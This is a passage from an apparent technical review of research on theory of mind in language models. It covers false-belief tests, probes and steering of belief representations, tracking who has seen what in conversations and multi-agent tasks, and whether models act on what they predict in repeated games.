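The two tasks may also be less equivalent than they look. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a much bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a good predictor could reasonably be less sure that someone would do it, which alone would lower the correlation. The comparison was with rules, not people, and people might not be perfectly consistent either.

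The experiment covers only one older model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers tested it in November 2024 and measured its answer probabilities directly, without letting it reason first. They expect similar results from other language models but did not test any. The results are good evidence that a model can do well on one task without a general theory of mind, but little evidence about whether later reasoning models have one.

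### Forty-one models and the word "thinks"

Researchers can also investigate what produces the answers by comparing many models whose size and training are public. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 192 short passages. In one passage, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. In the matched true-belief control, David sees her move it. Both versions stop before the final word, and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "garage" and "fridge". They varied which location was mentioned first and which was mentioned last, so a model could not do well just by repeating the first or last one.

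Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to the character's knowledge: their probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction when the character had seen the move. A model can meet this standard and still often choose the wrong location. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average across all models was 56.4%, not far above chance.

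Model size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy, which rose about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But the best models had 13 billion parameters and beat related models with 32 billion. Seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to the character's knowledge, yet their accuracy ranged from 58% to 73%. The study left out the strongest commercial models because their makers do not publish such details.

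The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Models leaned more towards the original location when the passage ended "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it ended with David going to fetch the wine. People had the same bias, about as strongly as the average model. Trott and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" hints that David may be wrong, because a speaker who knows that the wine is in the garage would normally say that David knows it is there. A model can learn this from how people use the word. But what the character had seen affected people much more than it affected any of the models, so people probably rely on something that these models did not learn from text.

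*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the same passages and looked at true and false beliefs separately. The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of OLMo 2, a model with public training data, after its initial training on text.

| Model and type of belief | Ending with "thinks" | Ending with an action |
|---|---|---|
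| 13 billion parameters, false belief | 94% | 54% |
| 13 billion parameters, true belief | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion parameters, false belief | 98% | 83% |
| 32 billion parameters, true belief | 35% | 75% |

With "thinks", the smaller of these models does very well on false beliefs but gets most of the true beliefs wrong. It mostly treats the character as mistaken, whatever the character saw. The larger model has the same problem, but less severely. Across all 17 models, instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests) partly reduced the effect of the wording, while training for reasoning strengthened it. This could help explain why some reasoning models did so badly on true-belief questions in ParaphrasedToMi, although those results came from different models and stories.

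Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether the wording was the cause. They calculated the average difference in activations, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, between passages with "thinks" and the same passages without it. They added that difference to the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as it processed a new passage. When the passage ended with an action, adding the difference improved the model's answers about false beliefs and worsened those about true ones. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The model's answers therefore depended on both the word and what the character had seen.

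A developer could therefore get different answers about agent B from "Where does B think the file is?" and "Which path will B open?", although the answers should match. An easy way to detect this bias is to ask both questions and include cases where B is up to date.

### Finding a belief inside a model

A model's answer may be wrong even though its activations contain the information needed to get it right. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such information in Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" to the story and recorded the model's activations at the end of the text.

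They then trained probes on the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and gives a yes-or-no answer. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would believe it. Probes on many parts of the model accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Most parts carried no information about Noor's belief, but probes on a group in the middle layers predicted it correctly more than 80% of the time.

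A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Zhu and colleagues pushed the model's activations in the direction that the probes associated with the character's false belief. They also tried random directions, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-7B, another small model. The last column of the table shows how often a model was right about both versions of a story, the one in which the character sees the change and the one in which she does not.

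| Model and change to its activations | False belief | True belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 49% | 72% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Pushing along this direction had a large effect on Mistral, and pushing along a random one had almost none, so the direction does influence the answers. The same push also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the character's action in false-belief cases from 30% to 40%, which suggests that the two tasks use some of the same internal processes.

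*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, seems too generous in taking these results as evidence that the models can appreciate that someone else holds a different belief. Mistral's activations contained usable information about what Noor believed, yet without help the model got two-thirds of the false-belief questions wrong. For DeepSeek, the push mainly replaced one bias with another. The model did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and it got both versions right hardly more often than before.

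In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) found that larger models represent beliefs better, and that fine-tuning (additional training on more specific data) improves these representations. But rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could still damage the representations, so the models' activations are fragile as well as their answers.

### How a model keeps Bob's beer apart from Carla's coffee

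Probes can show where information is, but not how a model arrives at an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps in three larger open models. In one of its stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to identify what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

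Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the researchers, the model does the following:

1. As it reads the story, it labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup beside the label for the drink. This binds the three together. It does the same for Bob, the bottle and the beer.
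3. When it reaches the question, it brings forward the labels for Carla and the cup, looks back for the place where they occur together, and retrieves the label "second drink".
4. It looks back again, this time for the second drink, and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. While reading, the model stores labels that let it find the information later. It does not work out every possible answer in advance, because the question has not appeared yet.

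The best evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. In the original, the right answer is coffee, the second drink. In the other, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the right answer is tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the final position from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied them in the late layers of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by that point. When they copied them in somewhat earlier layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so this answer makes sense if the copied activations carried the label "first drink". It would be hard to explain if the model were just repeating a familiar answer.

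A third lookback handles what the characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model labels that sentence and later uses the label to retrieve information about Carla, so it can answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about exactly what this step retrieves.

So these models have a systematic method for working out what a character knows in a simple story, and it works for many names, objects and drinks. But the characters have no desires and the models never predict what they will do, so the experiment does not show that the models have a general theory of how beliefs and desires cause action. The prompt also gives the rules for forming beliefs and specifies who can observe whom, whereas the 2023 version of GPT-4 had trouble when it had to infer what a character could see. The researchers analysed only models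 that answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and only the stories those models got right. Many smaller models did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 31% right when the story specified who could see whom, even after instruction tuning.

Much of this machinery may also not be specific to reasoning about minds, since a model could use the same labels to answer what Carla put in the cup. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examined how models of 7 and 14 billion parameters separate belief from reality, using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It found that the activations that controlled the colour in an answer about Anna's belief also controlled it in an answer about the real cup. A different set of activations, at the end of the question, determined whether the model reported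 the belief or the fact.

When Steele and colleagues removed the part of one model that selects beliefs, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the belief-selecting part to answer questions about beliefs, at least in sentences like these. The researchers point out that they did not test whether the models can predict an action from a belief.

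### When success is enough

Muchovej and colleagues hold that a system without a unified causal model of mental states and behaviour does not have theory of mind, however well it answers. This definition is reasonable and fits the original reason for calling the ability a theory, but psychologists disagree about whether people use such a model. Hu and colleagues mention two rival accounts, in which people either simulate what they would do in another's place or judge mental states directly from visible features of behaviour. If either account is right, this definition could exclude people too.

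Some philosophers emphasize prediction instead. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an interpretationist view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. This view is about having beliefs, but a similar argument applies to understanding another agent's beliefs. If agent A reliably predicts what agent B will do across the situations they share, it is unclear what A would gain in practice from making its predictions in a particular way.

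This reply holds when the situations stay the same and someone checks the results. If A has predicted B correctly 300 times in a row, and the cases were independent and typical of the work, its error rate on such cases is probably below 1%. A developer who needs only that can ignore the mechanism. An elegant mechanism also doesn't make up for wrong predictions, as Mistral's unused information about Noor shows.

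The reply is weaker when the work changes or when the cases that matter are rare. In a project where files rarely move, an agent that ignores beliefs could make no mistakes for months, then fail the first time a file moves. Running more of the usual tests would not reveal the problem. A developer can test rare cases deliberately but has to think of them first, and evidence about the mechanism can help identify them. For instance, if a model relies on sentences about who saw what, the obvious test is a record without any such sentences.

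## Keeping track of who has seen what

To work out from a log what agent B believes, another agent first has to determine which of the recorded events reached B.

### Two operations

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, split this work into two operations. For agent a at time t:

H(a,t) = Access(a, events, rules)

b(a,t) = Update(b(a,0), H(a,t), rules)

Access keeps only the events that the agent saw, caused or heard about. These events, H, are the agent's information access. Update revises the agent's initial belief, b(a,0), using only the events in H. The rules specify what an agent can observe, when a message counts as received, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

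In the example of the moved configuration file, the two operations give the following.

| Event | Part of B's access? | Where the file is | Where B thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| B opens the file at the old path | Yes | Old path | Old path |
| A moves the file | No | New path | Old path |
| A sends a notice while B waits for a long command | Not yet | New path | Old path |
| The command returns and B reads the notice | Yes | New path | New path |

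A could be wrong about what B has seen, for instance by assuming that B knows about the move as soon as A has sent the notice. A could also know that B has seen only the old path but still give the new one as B's belief, because that is where the file is. In the second and third rows, B has learned nothing, so A should treat B's belief as unchanged.

Yin and colleagues assume that agents remember everything accurately. In software agents, compaction can remove a notice that B has already read, so a full version for them would also need a rule for forgetting.

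### Conversations that people leave and rejoin

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of information access. It has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations, which a language model wrote and crowdworkers checked. People chat about a topic such as pets, and sometimes one of them leaves for a coffee or a phone call and comes back later. The model being tested reads the whole conversation, including what the absent person missed.

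In one conversation, Kailey goes for a coffee, and Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Each set of questions starts from a fact, here the dog's breed, and asks about it in three ways:

- **Belief:** What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- **Answerability:** Who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed? The model first lists the people, then answers yes or no for each person.
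- **Information access:** The same as answerability, in both formats, except that the question also tells the model the breed.

All six versions depend on who was present when Linda mentioned the breed. The "All" score therefore counts a set as correct only if the model gets every version right, excluding the belief question that it answers in its own words. A stricter score includes that question too.

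The June 2023 version of GPT-4 chose the right belief 73.3% of the time, but it listed exactly the right people in only 37.8% of the answerability questions and 36.4% of the information-access questions. Its "All" score was 12.3%, which rose to 26.6% when it was asked to think step by step. Students scored 87.5%. Kim and colleagues use the term "illusory theory of mind" for cases where a model answers one version of a question correctly but fails another that needs the same reasoning.

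When models made mistakes in listing who had heard a piece of information, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. Answering step by step reduced wrong inclusions, but it made most models leave out more people who had heard the information. Some reasoning models later showed a similar pattern on Sally-Anne stories, doing better on questions about false beliefs but worse on questions about true ones.

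Someone who missed part of a conversation may also have a wrong belief about what was said, rather than no belief. In another conversation, Anna tells Sabrina that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then comes back and hears Anna say that upbeat songs get her going. According to the answer key, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with upbeat songs. Gina could reasonably guess that from what she heard, but "Gina doesn't know" would also be a reasonable answer.

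### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, Lukas Frei reran the test on newer models, using 174 of its 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 had the highest "All" score, 67.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The models were still much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing who knew something, whereas the students had done about equally well on both.

This is a large improvement, though the jump from 12.3% probably overstates it. GPT-4 got that score without thinking step by step, so 26.6% is a fairer starting point if the newer models reasoned before answering. Frei also graded lists and yes-or-no answers with a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which may accept correct answers that the original study's fixed text patterns would have missed. The questions have been public since 2023, so they may also be in the newer models' training data.

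The human score is also uncertain, because it comes from 32 sets, each answered by one student. The students got 28 sets fully correct, which is compatible with a true rate from about 72% to 95%. They also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which the researchers considered redundant, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. The models probably still trail people, but the gap could be much smaller than 20 points.

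All-or-nothing scoring rewards consistency, and reasoning seems to help models answer consistently. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models' lead over most other models was larger on FANToM than on any other test they compared, and suggested that this scoring was the reason.

Frei describes two typical errors. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins. Claude Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with knowing about the trip because Josue had told the group. GPT-5.5 was instead too cautious. It left people off its lists when the conversation did not explicitly say that they knew something, even if they had been there to hear it.

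Some answers in the answer key are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he believes she knows it, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, and Frei thinks this is not obviously wrong. A reader suggested that models might be keeping track of who is who instead of who heard what. Frei agreed that this was a competing explanation and proposed grading the models' reasoning along with their answers.

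### Which operation fails

FANToM's scores do not show whether a model fails to track who perceived what or fails to infer what each character believes as a result. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested these abilities separately on eight models, including GPT-4o. When asked who had perceived each utterance in a FANToM conversation, the models answered correctly for 92.6% of utterances on average, missing roughly one per conversation. Giving them the correct list of who had perceived what hardly helped them answer the usual belief questions when the character's belief was false.

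The models therefore seemed to have more trouble with the update. Jung and colleagues attribute this to weak inhibition, meaning the models could not set aside information the character lacked. Scores rose when they deleted everything the character had missed, leaving the models nothing to set aside.

Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, found more trouble with tracking who has access to information. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label beliefs from 895 short stories in seven ways. Labeling whether the information was private, shared or public was one of the models' weakest areas, with 56% to 75% of labels correct.

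These results conflict less than they seem to, because listing who was in the room is easier than judging whether information is shared, which can also depend on what people told each other or could infer. The labels are also imperfect. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the answer key after the researchers checked its labels against human ones on 21 stories. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small scored higher than GPT-5 on this label (75% against 67%), which would be surprising if the scores reflected only skill.

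Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but treated a character as knowing about an event the character had missed. In their example, a Sally-Anne story, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket while Bob is out. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also answer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket, which is wrong because Bob doesn't know she moved it.

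### Alice and Bob's house

Yin and colleagues tested newer models and connected the models' beliefs to tasks that a program can check. Three were small open models, Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which ran with reasoning off. The others, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol, ran with medium reasoning.

In the first set of tasks, the model reads an account of Alice and Bob walking between rooms in a simulated household, moving objects and sending each other messages. Under the rules, moving an object does not change an absent person's belief about where it is. Seeing an object overrides a conflicting message received at the same time. Someone who looks for an object and does not find it no longer knows where it is, unless they have learned of another place.

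The researchers paused 43 of these episodes at 218 moments in total. They asked where the objects were, which locations each person had evidence for, and where each person now thought each object was. They sent each question as a separate request, so a wrong answer to one could not affect the next. For the last column of the table, the researchers supplied the locations that each person had evidence for.

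| Model | Where objects are | Each person's evidence | Each person's beliefs | Beliefs, evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 93.1% | 33.8% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.6% | 24.2% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.3% | 42.3% | 62.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0% | 86.5% | 94.7% | 99.6% |

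All six models understood what had happened in the house, but they differed widely in how accurately they tracked what Alice and Bob knew about it. Gemini made almost no mistakes. Claude got more than a quarter of the beliefs wrong, but most of those errors disappeared when the researchers supplied the evidence Alice and Bob had, which suggests that Claude mainly had trouble working out who had seen what. The two smallest models improved much less, so they also had trouble working out how that evidence would change Alice's and Bob's beliefs.

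The evidence scores are low partly because an answer had to include every location a person had ever had evidence for, even outdated ones, and no others. GPT-6.1 could therefore do better on beliefs than on evidence, since a belief usually depends only on the latest event.

The next table separates beliefs that matched the facts, beliefs that were stale, and cases where the person did not know where the object was.

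| Model | Belief matches the facts | Person doesn't know | Stale belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 54% | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59% | 73% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80% | 46% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 99% | 88% |

Five of the six models did worst on stale beliefs. The sixth, Claude, did worst when the person didn't know where the object was, and those cases account for nearly three-quarters of its errors. Presumably it often gave a location that it knew from the story but the person didn't know.

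Yin and colleagues also separated beliefs that should have stayed the same from beliefs that should have changed. Claude was wrong about 35.7% of the beliefs for which the person had learned nothing new, and 7.6% of those that new evidence should have changed. GPT-6.1 had the opposite pattern, with error rates of 4.4% and 15.9%. However, only 170 beliefs should have changed, so GPT-6.1's 15.9% is about 27 errors and Claude's 7.6% is about 13. Both models made more errors in total on beliefs that should have stayed the same, because there were over 2,000 of them. Each model ran only once, on moments from the same 43 episodes, so another run could give somewhat different rates.

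### From beliefs to errands

The researchers then had the models use these beliefs. They told each model who should fetch an object, and the model had to say where that person thought it was. The models got between 67% and 88% of these questions right. When the researchers supplied the correct beliefs, five models got all 218 questions right and the sixth got 216.

A right answer here is weak evidence that a model has tracked everyone's beliefs correctly, because each question depends on a single belief. Qwen3.5 4B gave 145 right answers, and each time it was wrong about some other belief. Gemini, by contrast, gave 30 wrong answers, and in 26 of those cases its separate account of everyone's beliefs was entirely correct.

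In a longer test, the model coordinated Alice and Bob. It could have them run errands, send messages or explore, and it had at most 20 decisions to finish the household's tasks. Supplying the correct beliefs raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen's successes from 22 to 30 out of 40 episodes, but made little difference to the three larger commercial models, which already succeeded in 37 or 38.

Qwen3.5 9B succeeded in only two episodes without the beliefs and one with them, although it had almost always named the right place when it had them. In 35 of the 40 episodes, under either condition, it never assigned an errand and kept sending Alice and Bob to explore. Its difficulty was running the household, which takes both functional theory of mind and ordinary planning.

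Yin and colleagues also ran simple scripts on 43 episodes. A script that assigned errands according to what Alice and Bob believed succeeded in 42, while one that used the objects' actual locations succeeded in only 13. The rules favour the first script because an errand has to start from where the person already thinks the object is. Software agents face a milder version of this problem. If A tells B to edit the file at a path that B has never seen, B may well manage, but it could also conclude that A means a different file.

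Carrying out an action and knowing what people learned from it were also separate abilities. In one experiment, either Claude or the researchers chose the route along which someone carried an object. Claude correctly identified 93.7% of people's beliefs afterwards when it had chosen the route, but 68.8% when the researchers had, even though every delivery succeeded. The routes sometimes differed, so people may have seen different things. If the difference in accuracy is real, an agent may keep better track of what others learn from its own plans than from plans it receives.

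### Perfect beliefs and poor plans

In the second set of tasks, five agents have to schedule five meetings. Each has a calendar with 16 time slots. A slot can be free, hold an appointment that the agent can move for a penalty, or hold one that cannot move. All five begin by sharing their calendars. Two of them then each learn that one of their movable appointments has become fixed. In the public version they tell everyone, and in the private version both tell the same third agent and no one else.

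The model reads everything and reports what each agent believes about all five calendars, which comes to 80 entries per agent. In a separate request, it gives the cheapest schedule each agent would propose based on what that agent knows. An agent that missed an update should propose a schedule that is right given its information, even if that schedule would fail in reality.

The researchers counted a model's answer about an agent's beliefs as correct only if all 80 entries were right. Otherwise, a model could score very well while ignoring the differences between agents. In the private stories used to compare models, assuming that every agent believed the true calendars would get 98.5% of the entries right, but only one agent in five completely right and none of the stale beliefs.

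In the 91 stories that allowed a direct comparison, Claude got all 455 sets of agents' beliefs completely right, but only 309 of its 455 schedules (67.9%) were the cheapest possible for the agent in question. Qwen3.5 9B did better on schedules than on beliefs, with 227 correct schedules and 66 correct sets of beliefs.

Claude struggled here mostly with the scheduling. On a matched group of 67 stories, it found 232 of the 335 best schedules on its own and 259 when the researchers gave it the correct beliefs in words. Of the 76 it still got wrong, 43 were workable but too expensive, and 33 clashed with something the agent knew.

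Scheduling is also a weak test of perspective in these tasks because a missed update seldom changes which schedule is best. In 466 of 485 cases, the same schedule was best for both the real calendars and the agent's beliefs. In the other 19, Gemini found the best schedule every time, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 13 times, Claude and GPT-6.1 10 times each, and the two smallest models never. Those 19 cases come from only six tasks, so they are weak evidence for ranking the models.

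In one story, agent B learns that its appointment in slot 8 has become fixed and tells only D. Asked to report the agents' beliefs, Qwen3.5 27B said that all five knew. Its report had 397 of 400 entries right but was fully correct for only two agents. When it planned the meetings in a separate request, it made the opposite mistake, so a developer who tested only one of these tasks would have missed one of the errors. It correctly gave the three uninformed agents a schedule that used slot 8, but also gave it to B, who knew that the slot was blocked.

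The instructions for the scheduling tasks warned the models not to replace what an agent believes with the true calendar. Agents seldom get that kind of warning in real work, so the same models may track beliefs less accurately there than they did on these tasks.

### Leaks between one mind and another

In many of these errors, the modelling agent attributes its own knowledge to the target and drops an old belief that the target still holds. The first mistake often causes the second, because the new fact replaces the old belief.

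Models can also mistake their own preferences for another agent's. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models from two families negotiate in pairs over five issues, with each side's priorities hidden from the other. They then gave the finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part, assigned it its own priorities, and asked what one of the negotiators cared about most. The model was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched that negotiator's and 51.6% when they were reversed. The transcript was identical in both cases, so the model must have been partly projecting its own priorities. An agent that begins by simulating others with its own thinking, as Cuzzolin suggests, risks making the same mistake.

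Models can also have trouble recovering a target's old belief after the target learns something that changes it. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested this with conversations in which someone changes their mind. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager explains that it needs 24 hours' notice. On multiple-choice questions with four options, six models averaged 63.9% on what the person believed after such a change, but only 27.7% on what the person had believed before it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, so it was favoring a wrong answer, most likely the newer belief.

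These were all older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may do much better. The ability matters for software agents because an agent's earlier beliefs can still have effects later. For example, to predict what B's long-running command will do after the file has moved, A needs to know what B believed when B started it.

### Reading the record and taking part

In FANToM and the tasks from Yin and colleagues, the model reads a complete record of events, though it may have to set aside much of what it knows. An agent taking part in the events has a harder job. A has only its own access, H(A,t), and has to work out B's access from that, including B's access to events that A never saw. For example, B may have found the move in the change log or moved the file again.

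A also has to notice when its information might be out of date. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) studied this with a text game in which the model is one of several players in a room. Players come and go while others move objects between containers. The model scores points when its team correctly names what a container holds, and it can spend points to ask or tell another player something. If the model left the room while others stayed, someone may have changed the contents since, so it should ask a teammate who knows.

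Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The best recent ones did about as well as ten human players at judging what others knew. But none did notably better than chance at recognising that their own information might be outdated, though the human players found this no harder than the other tasks. When the models could reason first, several recent ones matched the human players on this too.

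Ackerman then gave longer stories to the recent models that had succeeded without reasoning. Adding irrelevant events made little difference, but the models' scores fell when another player's belief changed more often, for instance by becoming false and then true again. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs and had trouble following many changes. An agent on a busy project would face many such changes.

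## From stating a belief to acting on it

Suppose agent A has moved a configuration file and left a link at the old path. When asked where agent B thinks the file is, A correctly names the old path. An hour later, A deletes the link because it looks like clutter. A knew what B believed but didn't use that knowledge when deciding to delete the link.

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) argues that most theory-of-mind tests for language models cannot detect this kind of failure because they measure literal theory of mind (correct answers) and not functional theory of mind (suitable actions). When testing people, researchers usually assume that someone who can predict a partner will also use the prediction. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the difference between literal and functional theory of mind as part of a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models.

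### Predicting rock and playing at random

To score literal theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues count how many of the partner's moves a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward a model missed by not playing the best response to its partner. Over T rounds,

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ), summed from t = 1 to T,

where rₜ is the reward the model got in round t and r\*ₜ is the reward the best response would have got.

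Their simplest test is rock-paper-scissors against a partner that repeats one move for 100 rounds. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which earns 100 points. A player that chooses at random earns about zero, so its regret is about 1 point per round.

Llama-2 70B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, predicted 92.1% of its partner's moves, but its regret was 0.857 per round, so it earned about 14 of the 100 available points. If it had played the best response to each of its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.119 per round. It would have had some regret because 7.9% of its predictions were wrong, and acting on a wrong prediction loses one point if it leads to a tie and two if it leads to a loss.

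| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32 billion parameters | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

The models tended to play all three moves about equally often. Game theorists recommend this against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it misses most of the available points against an opponent that never changes how it plays.

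The high prediction scores are less impressive than they look, because after fifty rounds of "rock", a model can predict another "rock" just by continuing a repetitive text, which language models learn to do early in training. The version of Llama-2 70B without chat training predicted even better (96.8%) but played even worse (a regret of 0.971). The weak play is a clearer failure, since playing well requires only knowing that the opponent keeps playing "rock" and the rules of the game.

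Riemer and colleagues tried many ways of prompting the models, in this game and two others. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither does than if both do. When Mixtral had to predict its partner's rock-paper-scissors move before choosing its own, it predicted 92% of the moves correctly, but its regret was 0.643, which was worse than with the plain prompt.

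Riemer and colleagues even told Llama-3 70B what move the partner was about to make. Its regret was then 0.238, or 0.153 if the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. The simple learning program did better without this help. If a player knows its partner will play rock but doesn't play paper, the failure is in choosing its own move rather than in predicting its partner's. The researchers attribute this failure to the difficulty of reasoning over a long prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, telling Llama-3 the partner's move worked much better when the prompt left out either the payoffs or the record of earlier rounds.

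All these models are old. The only reasoning model in the study, a small one trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. It predicted badly but played about as well as the learning program. It did much worse in two of the three games when its partner played tit-for-tat, a strategy in which the partner's moves depend on what the model has just done. In rock-paper-scissors, its regret rose to 0.906.

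### Repeated games with newer models

No published study has repeated this exact experiment on current models, but Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) come close in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs, and compared the models with 411 people who had played the same programs. Some of the programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Others looked for patterns in the opponent's play.

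GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash won more often than people against the rule-following programs, mainly because they found the pattern sooner; people eventually reached a similar win rate. The open model GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, which fits the idea that models play worse when the record of past moves is long. Neither the models nor the people could exploit the most complex rule. Since these rules are harder than "always play rock", the failure that Riemer and colleagues found has probably disappeared from the best models. However, Wang and colleagues did not ask for predictions, so their results cannot show whether the models now act on what they predict.

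In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or doesn't. The model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its choices. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's move before choosing its own raised its average payoff from 18.5 to 27.8, about the same as people's. GPT-5 earned 26.6 without being asked to predict.

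Gemini 2.0 Flash also gained from predicting first (14.2 to 22.4), although its predictions were worse than chance. DeepSeek gained too, with predictions no better than chance. More accurate predictions therefore can't be the whole reason for these gains. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped partly by making the models less likely to keep repeating the same choice.

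*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) most clearly separates inferring an opponent's beliefs from using them. The model plays hide-and-seek with two hiding places, and the seeker wins if both players choose the same one. Its opponents are programs with explicit beliefs about what the model will do next, so the researchers know exactly what each opponent believes in every round.

GPT-5.4 first estimated the opponent's belief, then used the estimate to predict the opponent's move and choose its own move. Its choice was the best available in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers replaced its estimate with the true belief, the share rose to 96.3%. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates had about twice the mean squared error that always answering "50%" would have had. GPT-5.4 had trouble estimating the opponent's belief but could use a correct one, whereas Llama-3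 often failed to use the partner's actual move. However, the 54 decisions come from only six matches, and a simple rule could turn a supplied belief into a good move.

Good play is also weak evidence of belief tracking in this game. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. It then won more often in both roles against the kind of opponent it had trained on, but its reports of the opponent's belief were still worse than a constant guess. With two options, any forecast on the right side of 50% leads to the same move, so a player can do well with a poor estimate.

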